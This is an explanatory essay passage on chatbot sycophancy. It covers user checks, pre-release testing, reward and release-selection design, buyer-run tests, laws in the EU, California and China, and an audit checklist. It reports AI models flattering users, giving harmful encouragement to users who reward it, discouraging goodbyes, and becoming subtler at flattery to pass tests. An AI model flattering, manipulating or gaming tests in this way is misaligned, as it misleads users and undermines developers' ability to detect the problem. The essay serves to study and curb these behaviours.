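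### What users can do

Brown and Brooks's two requirements, detecting exploitation and being able to respond, are hard for users to meet alone. Ordinary attention is probably not enough, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly. The experiments don't show that training people to notice flattery would fail.

One quick check is to present the same plan in two separate chats, once as your own and once as a rival's. If the verdict changes, at least one of the answers depends on what you seem to want to hear. Neither answer is necessarily right, since the chatbot may be too kind to your plan and too harsh on a rival's. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, quotes a similar standard from OpenAI's rules for its models, under which the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not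 depend on how the user phrases the question.

Checks like this make sense before someone signs a lease or stops taking medicine. Few people will run one on every answer, and someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to ask it for a second opinion. Teaching users is worthwhile, but it leaves the checking to the people who know least about the product.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

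In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a sycophantic model update, even though its written rules already prohibited sycophancy when it released the update. Public tests for sycophancy were available, but the company's release checks did not include any, as Georgetown Law notes from OpenAI's own account. The episode is evidence that a written rule is not enough, but it provides little evidence about how well testing works.

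There is some evidence that testing helps. OpenAI measured sycophancy while it trained GPT-5, and sycophantic replies to its test prompts fell by more than half. A lower score can have more than one cause, however, as Hafer‐Hahmann's copepods showed. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with users who are wrong, and trains two new versions (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Difference |
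|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| New version A | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| New version B | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

A test with only mistaken users would give both new versions the same score, even though version A has merely become more disagreeable and is no better than the original at telling good ideas from bad ones. A useful test therefore needs users who are right as well as users who are wrong, just as Hafer‐Hahmann needed uninfected copepods.

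The test also has to include the situations that bring out the habit. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Hafer‐Hahmann, infected animals were 0.63 standard deviations more exposed to predators than uninfected ones when the right predator, or a sign of it, was present. With no predator present, the estimate was only 0.29, and the true effect could have been zero. A sycophancy test of trivia questions could similarly miss a chatbot that flatters people about their novels or their marriages.

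Tests can also easily miss rare users. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it. A company that tests its model on randomly chosen conversations needs about 150 of them for a 95% chance of including even one such user, and one conversation won't show a pattern. Writing many test conversations for each vulnerable group makes more sense.

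A good test can lose its value once developers train against it. A chatbot might stop calling a business plan brilliant but still leave out the plan's worst flaw, or mention only the evidence the plan's owner will like. Georgetown Law reports that AI experts warn sycophancy may become more skilful and harder to detect. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some test questions out of training, replacing them often, and asking experts what an answer left out.

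### Changing what gets rewarded

The most direct defence is to stop rewarding the model for user reactions. When Han and colleagues gave no weight to predicted hearts, the chatbot did not develop the extra farewells seen in the versions trained on them. But reactions also help developers identify bad answers, and a company that stops rewarding them may lose some usage to a more pleasing rival. Asking for ratings after the outcome is known, as Liang and colleagues did, keeps some of the information about bad answers.

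However, a company that keeps user reactions out of training can still use them to decide which model to release. Suppose it trains five candidates without any user signals, then releases the one that people use most. If flattery and use have a correlation of 0.3 among the candidates, and both follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 0.35 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. (The most used of five is typically 1.16 standard deviations above average in use, and 0.3 × 1.16 is about 0.35.) If each successor starts from the winner's level and new candidates vary just as much, flattery rises by about 1.4 standard deviations in four releases, even though the company can truthfully say it never trained on engagement.

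A developer can guard against this by setting a limit on sycophancy that every candidate must meet before anyone looks at its popularity. The developer has to reject even popular candidates that fail, or the limit will be as ineffective as the testers' doubts were in April 2025.

Measuring welfare over months can catch harms that early tests miss, but the results come late. If a harm takes a year to appear and the company releases a model every three months, four successors may already have inherited the behaviour that causes it. One remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a year and compare their sleep, friendships, work and use of the chatbot with everyone else's. These users would miss some improvements, so they should be free to leave the group. If many do, the comparison becomes less reliable.

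A company must also be willing to act on what it finds. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, but feedback about that model shaped its successors. Before retiring a model for harmful behaviour, a company should test whether the replacement behaves the same way.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether any of this has happened. As of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its corrections after the April update and had not arranged independent verification.

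### Buyers with their own tests

When a large buyer tests models on its own past cases, it should include some where the employee asking the question is confidently wrong. It should also keep the test questions private.

A developer that learns to pass a public test once can pass it everywhere, just as a parasite that can infect one of a population of identical hosts can infect them all. If 20 buyers each write their own questions and keep them secret, a model adapted to one buyer's questions gains little with the others. Varied offspring can protect a host species in the same way. Buyers lose this protection if they all hire the same testing firm and it reuses its questions.

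Buyers' tests probably work best for accuracy, because mistakes hurt the buyer. They are less likely to protect users when the buyer profits from the harm. For example, a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may test carefully to find the version that keeps lonely people talking.

### What law can reach

A law can regulate the process that selects a chatbot's habits, or only the effects those habits have on people. Three well-known texts show the difference. Rules in this area change quickly, so anyone judging a real case should check the version in force.

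The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whose aim or effect is to distort people's decisions in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. But a company could argue that a flattering habit nobody chose is not "purposefully" manipulative, and a small harm to each of millions of users may not count as significant. The ban also doesn't stop companies from training AI systems on people's approval.

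As signed in October 2025, California's companion chatbot act, Senate Bill 243, also dealt mainly with effects. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The bill as first introduced went further by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. That requirement would have covered the traits that raise deployment, whether or not anyone had designed them, but legislators removed it before passing the bill.

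The draft rules on human-like AI that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to regulating the selection process. They would have banned providers from making dependence a design goal, though this would not cover a habit that nobody designed. They would also have required separate consent before a provider trained on users' conversations. This would limit the supply of user signals but could make them less representative. Suppose 10% of users are strongly attached to an AI companion, and 60% of them consent, compared with 20% of other users. Attached users would then make up a quarter of those who consent, and training may favour whatever attached them.

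Regulators can change a product, as the Italian authority's pressure on Replika showed. It is harder to show that regulators leave users better off, since the change distressed many of Replika's users. Heavy penalties can also backfire if regulators judge models badly. In Lo and Zhao's calculations, the penalties then favour models that only appear to help.

A modest law could require companies to record which user signals they train on, how each candidate model scored for sycophancy, and why they chose the one they released. Georgetown Law's list of open questions about the April update covers much of this, including who approved the release and what score a model needed to pass. Without these records, a regulator can't tell whether selection for flattery happened, though keeping them would not stop it.

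### A checklist for auditing one product

An auditor should choose one habit, such as praising business plans or objecting when users say goodbye, and ask:

1. Signal: Do users' ratings, return visits or spending affect training, the choice of release, or both? Does the habit raise those numbers when everything else about the model stays the same?
2. Variation: Did the candidate models differ in this habit? Ask for the scores of the rejected candidates as well as the winner.
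3. Inheritance: Did the next model reuse weights, data, answers or reward models that could pass the habit on? Does the habit fade when developers retrain without the suspected reward?
4. Cost to users: Do people with the habit-free version do better or worse after several months? Check vulnerable groups separately, and ask people whether they got what they came for.
5. Power to withdraw: Who can stop a release or retire a model when it is popular? Has that person ever done so, and did the replacement lack the habit?

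If the answers on signal, variation or inheritance rule out selection, the auditor should check whether the habit was designed deliberately or is a by-product of the training text. If selection did favour the habit but users are better off with it, the company should keep it.
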